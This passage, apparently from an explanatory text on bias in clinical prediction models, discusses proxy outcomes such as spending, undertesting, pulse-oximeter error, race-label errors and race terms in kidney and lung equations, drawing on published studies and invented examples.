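| Gap | 2.10 | 0.02 |

The gap and the direct effect both disappear. A model that fits these records well will show the same effects, so comparing its score with the recorded outcome won't reveal the error. Linking the records to insurers' claims could, because claims include stays at other hospitals, though not those of uninsured patients.

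### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a misleading outcome comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified for the program automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

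The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their later spending and health. They then compared patients with similar scores:

| Outcome | Score level | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

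This score would probably have counted as fair in a path analysis with spending as the outcome. Race was not an input, so it had no direct effect on the score. Black and White patients with the same score also had similar later spending, so the score added little to the differences already in the outcome.

But spending depends on access to care as well as illness, and access differs by race. When illness has its own node, the analyst can compare equally ill patients. Black patients' spending was $1,801 a year lower than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower when the specific conditions were also the same. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport and child care, as well as distrust and discrimination.

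To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation uses patients' actual illness, which can't be known in advance, they also trained new models as a more realistic test of what a hospital could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted spending and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

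Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

A second outcome, the number of chronic conditions, revealed the error here, but that count also comes from records and includes only diagnosed conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked clinical measurements too. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

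### Patients whom nobody tested

Developers often treat patients without a test result as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) presents a causal graph of this situation, in which group and clinical characteristics affect whether a doctor orders a test. The recorded label is positive only if the patient has the condition and gets the test. *Undertesting* means one group is less likely to get a test than another at the same risk.

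In one simulation, everyone with a risk score of at least 5 had the condition. Doctors tested all such patients in the low-risk group but used a higher cutoff, up to 7, in the high-risk group. Raising that cutoff widened the gap between the groups in discrimination, meaning how well a model ranked patients. Undertesting the low-risk group produced a gap of at most 0.01, because fewer of its members had the condition. If the groups had identical characteristics and risks, undertesting would produce no gap. Equal discrimination is therefore poor evidence that the groups were tested equally.

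Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, looked for testing differences in real emergency departments. In Boston, White patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. Most of this 9.1-point difference disappeared when the researchers matched visits on age, sex, complaint and urgency:

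| Test (White minus Black, percentage points, after matching) | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Models of infection and heart damage from the same hospital could therefore err in opposite directions. The matched rates do not show which patients needed the tests, and matching on urgency could hide bias in how nurses assigned it. (The results were similar without that match.)

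A *threshold test* accounts for differences in need by estimating how high a patient's risk has to be before doctors order a test. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) found higher thresholds for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients in most of the counties it examined.

The most direct check is to test everyone. UK Biobank, a large British study, analyzed blood from all its participants at enrollment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They also trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, then counted how many undiagnosed cases would be found with each set if the 10% of people with the highest scores were tested.

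| Blood result in the range for | No diagnosis or treatment on record | Of these, recorded within five years | Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

For diabetes, the choice of label mattered most for non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. It did so by selecting 74% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. Some of those results may overstate the disease, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

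Anemia showed the opposite pattern. Non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have their anemia recorded within five years, and severity did not explain the difference. An analyst therefore can't assume that the minority group is the underdiagnosed one.

Few hospitals can test everyone, but clinicians can review the charts of a random sample from each group, including patients without a diagnosis. This finds abnormal results that nobody acted on, but misses illness for which the chart contains no evidence.

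If a disease gets steadily worse, its stage at diagnosis is also evidence of how long diagnosis was delayed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) treats the true stage as a hidden variable and test results as occasional observations of it. It estimates how many people would be diagnosed if doctors tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group. This preserves the effect of group on disease and blocks the effect of group on testing.

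In simulated data, an uncorrected model predicted too few cases in the undertested group, with 1.34 actual diagnoses for each one it predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.02. The method assumes that late-stage disease is equally likely to lead to a test in every group, which would be wrong if some very ill people cannot reach a doctor.

### Oxygen sensors on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It tends to read too high on darker skin, so a patient's oxygen can be dangerously low while the reading looks acceptable. Doctors call this *hidden hypoxemia*. A sample of arterial blood gives a more accurate value.

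If the record contains only the sensor reading, an analysis can hold the reading fixed but not the patient's true oxygen level. A Black patient and a White patient with the same reading may have different true oxygen levels, and any resulting difference in outcomes will look like a direct effect of race.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how this error affects invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Their graph adds a second mediator block to the standard fairness model. The first block, W, contains laboratory results and vital signs. The second, V, contains the sensor reading, the arterial value and the difference between them. Age, sex and earlier illness are confounders. The effect they isolate runs from race to V to ventilation:

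Effect through oxygen measurements = E[Y(Black)] − E[Y(Black, V(White, W(Black)))]

Y is the rate or duration of ventilation. In the last term, patients are treated as Black and have the other measurements they would have as Black patients, but their oxygen measurements are those that White patients with the same other measurements would have.

The researchers used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. A positive number means more or longer ventilation for Black patients:

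| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate (percentage points) | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| Ventilation duration (hours) | 2.3 | 7.4 |

The measurements seem to have had little influence on who received ventilation, perhaps because clinicians also used other information. They had more influence on how long it lasted. Zhang and colleagues also show that leaving W out of the analysis can reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

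These hours reflect more than sensor error. V includes patients' actual arterial oxygen, so real differences in oxygen also count toward the effect. The researchers note that the Boston result resembles known racial differences in end-of-life care. But in both databases, Black patients had much longer ventilation when the sensor read 90% to 95% and exceeded the arterial value by 10 to 20 points. Hidden hypoxemia would be expected to produce this pattern, although some of these subgroups were small.

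The analysis also requires that no hidden variable affects both W and V, but unrecorded lung damage could change both breathing rate and oxygen. The 95% interval for the Boston duration, 6.9 to 7.9 hours, is surprisingly narrow for fewer than 5,000 admissions and probably understates the uncertainty.

A hospital can look for the error in its own records by pairing each sensor reading with an arterial sample taken within minutes and comparing the differences across groups. Patients whose doctors trusted a falsely reassuring reading may never have had a sample, so samples taken at scheduled times would be better evidence.

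### Errors in the group label

Hospitals usually record race at registration, where staff may ask the patient, guess from appearance, choose "other" or leave the field blank. In the emergency department study, the Boston hospital listed Hispanic or Latino as a separate race, so the researchers could not include its Black and White Hispanic patients. The Michigan hospital did not use that category. Researchers also handle missing labels differently. The emergency study excluded patients of unknown race, while Obermeyer and colleagues had self-reported race but counted everyone without another recorded race or ethnicity as White.

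The invented example shows how label errors distort each effect. In one version, staff record a random 10% of each group as the other group. In another, a quarter of group B's severely ill patients (6% of the group) arrive too ill to report their group, and staff leave the label blank. The analyst then either counts these patients as group A or leaves them out.

| Effect on readmissions (invented example, points) | Correct labels | 10% swapped at random | Blank counted as A | Blank left out |
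|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Indirect | 3.30 | 2.64 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
| Spurious | −3.20 | −2.47 | −3.12 | −3.18 |
| Gap | 2.10 | 1.68 | −1.05 | 0.49 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Random errors shrink every effect by 20% to 25%, so the analyst underestimates the disparity but gets its direction right. Errors related to illness can distort the estimates far more. Counting patients with blank labels as group A nearly eliminates the indirect effect and reverses the gap, because the sickest members of group B now raise group A's average. Merging these patients into "other" has the same result as leaving them out.

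An analyst can detect such errors by asking a random sample of patients their race and comparing the answers with the record. The analyst should make this comparison separately for sicker and healthier patients, and for each type of insurance, because an overall error rate would not distinguish between the columns above.

If race is missing, researchers sometimes estimate it from surname and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) does this for an algorithm that guides osteoporosis treatment, then recalculates the disparity under different assumed levels of error in the estimates. This is better than treating the estimates as facts, but the errors are unlikely to be random because address is related to access to care as well as to race.

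### The race term in kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Muscle produces creatinine, so its level doesn't depend only on the kidneys. According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), the developers of one equation noticed that it consistently underestimated kidney function in Black patients, so they added a race term to correct it.

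According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%, and the proposed explanation was greater muscle mass. The 16% was a residual, the average difference left after the equation had used its other inputs, and a regression cannot show what causes a residual. Muscle, diet, medication and the choice of study participants could all contribute, and the race term would look the same whichever was responsible.

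Doctors generally suspect chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60. The 16% adjustment raises an estimate of 55 to about 64, which could delay a diagnosis or a referral for transplant. Coots and colleagues reply that the older equations were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients. Both points can be correct, because an adjustment that is right on average is still wrong for a Black patient with little muscle.

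Newer equations published in 2021 omit race. One uses only creatinine, age and sex, and another adds the blood marker cystatin C, which also provides a check on creatinine. In the UK Biobank study, Jeong and colleagues counted kidney function as reduced only if separate estimates from the two markers were both below 60.

Equations for lung function have also included race terms. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes finding the individual characteristics behind such terms by removing race from the equation, adding variables that might explain the difference, and testing the new equation on other populations. Its data also show why a difference that remains after adjustment is weak evidence of biology. Among healthy non-smokers, after adjustment for age and sex, lung measurements for people of "other or unknown" race were 445 milliliters lower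 in UK Biobank and 695 milliliters lower in a US survey. People in that category have no shared biology, and the category includes different people in each country.

### When a race term corrects for poor data

The strongest argument for keeping a race term is that an input may be less reliable in one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) make this case for colorectal cancer screening in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. In their study, adding race increased the share of Black participants in the predicted high-risk group. Family history was a key input, and the quality of that data varied by race. If Black participants' family histories are less complete, a recorded "no" is weaker evidence of low risk for them than for White participants, and a race term can adjust for this.

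Suppose that in the invented example the records miss half of group B's severe illness. Then 88 of every 100 patients in group B appear not to be severely ill, but 12 of those 88 are. The original formula would underestimate the average risk of the 88 by about 4 points. Adding 4 points to each patient's estimate would correct the average, but the estimates would then be 4 points too high for the 76 who are not severely ill and about 26 points too low for the other 12. Recording illness properly would help those 12 much more than adding points.

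The correction works because the readmission records show that these patients return more often than the formula predicts. If the records also miss readmissions, a race term can make the predictions worse. In the example where patients return to other hospitals, the true direct effect is 2.0 points, but a model fitted to the recorded readmissions would give group B almost no extra points. An analyst should check the outcome, through linked data or chart review, before using a race term to compensate for a poor input.
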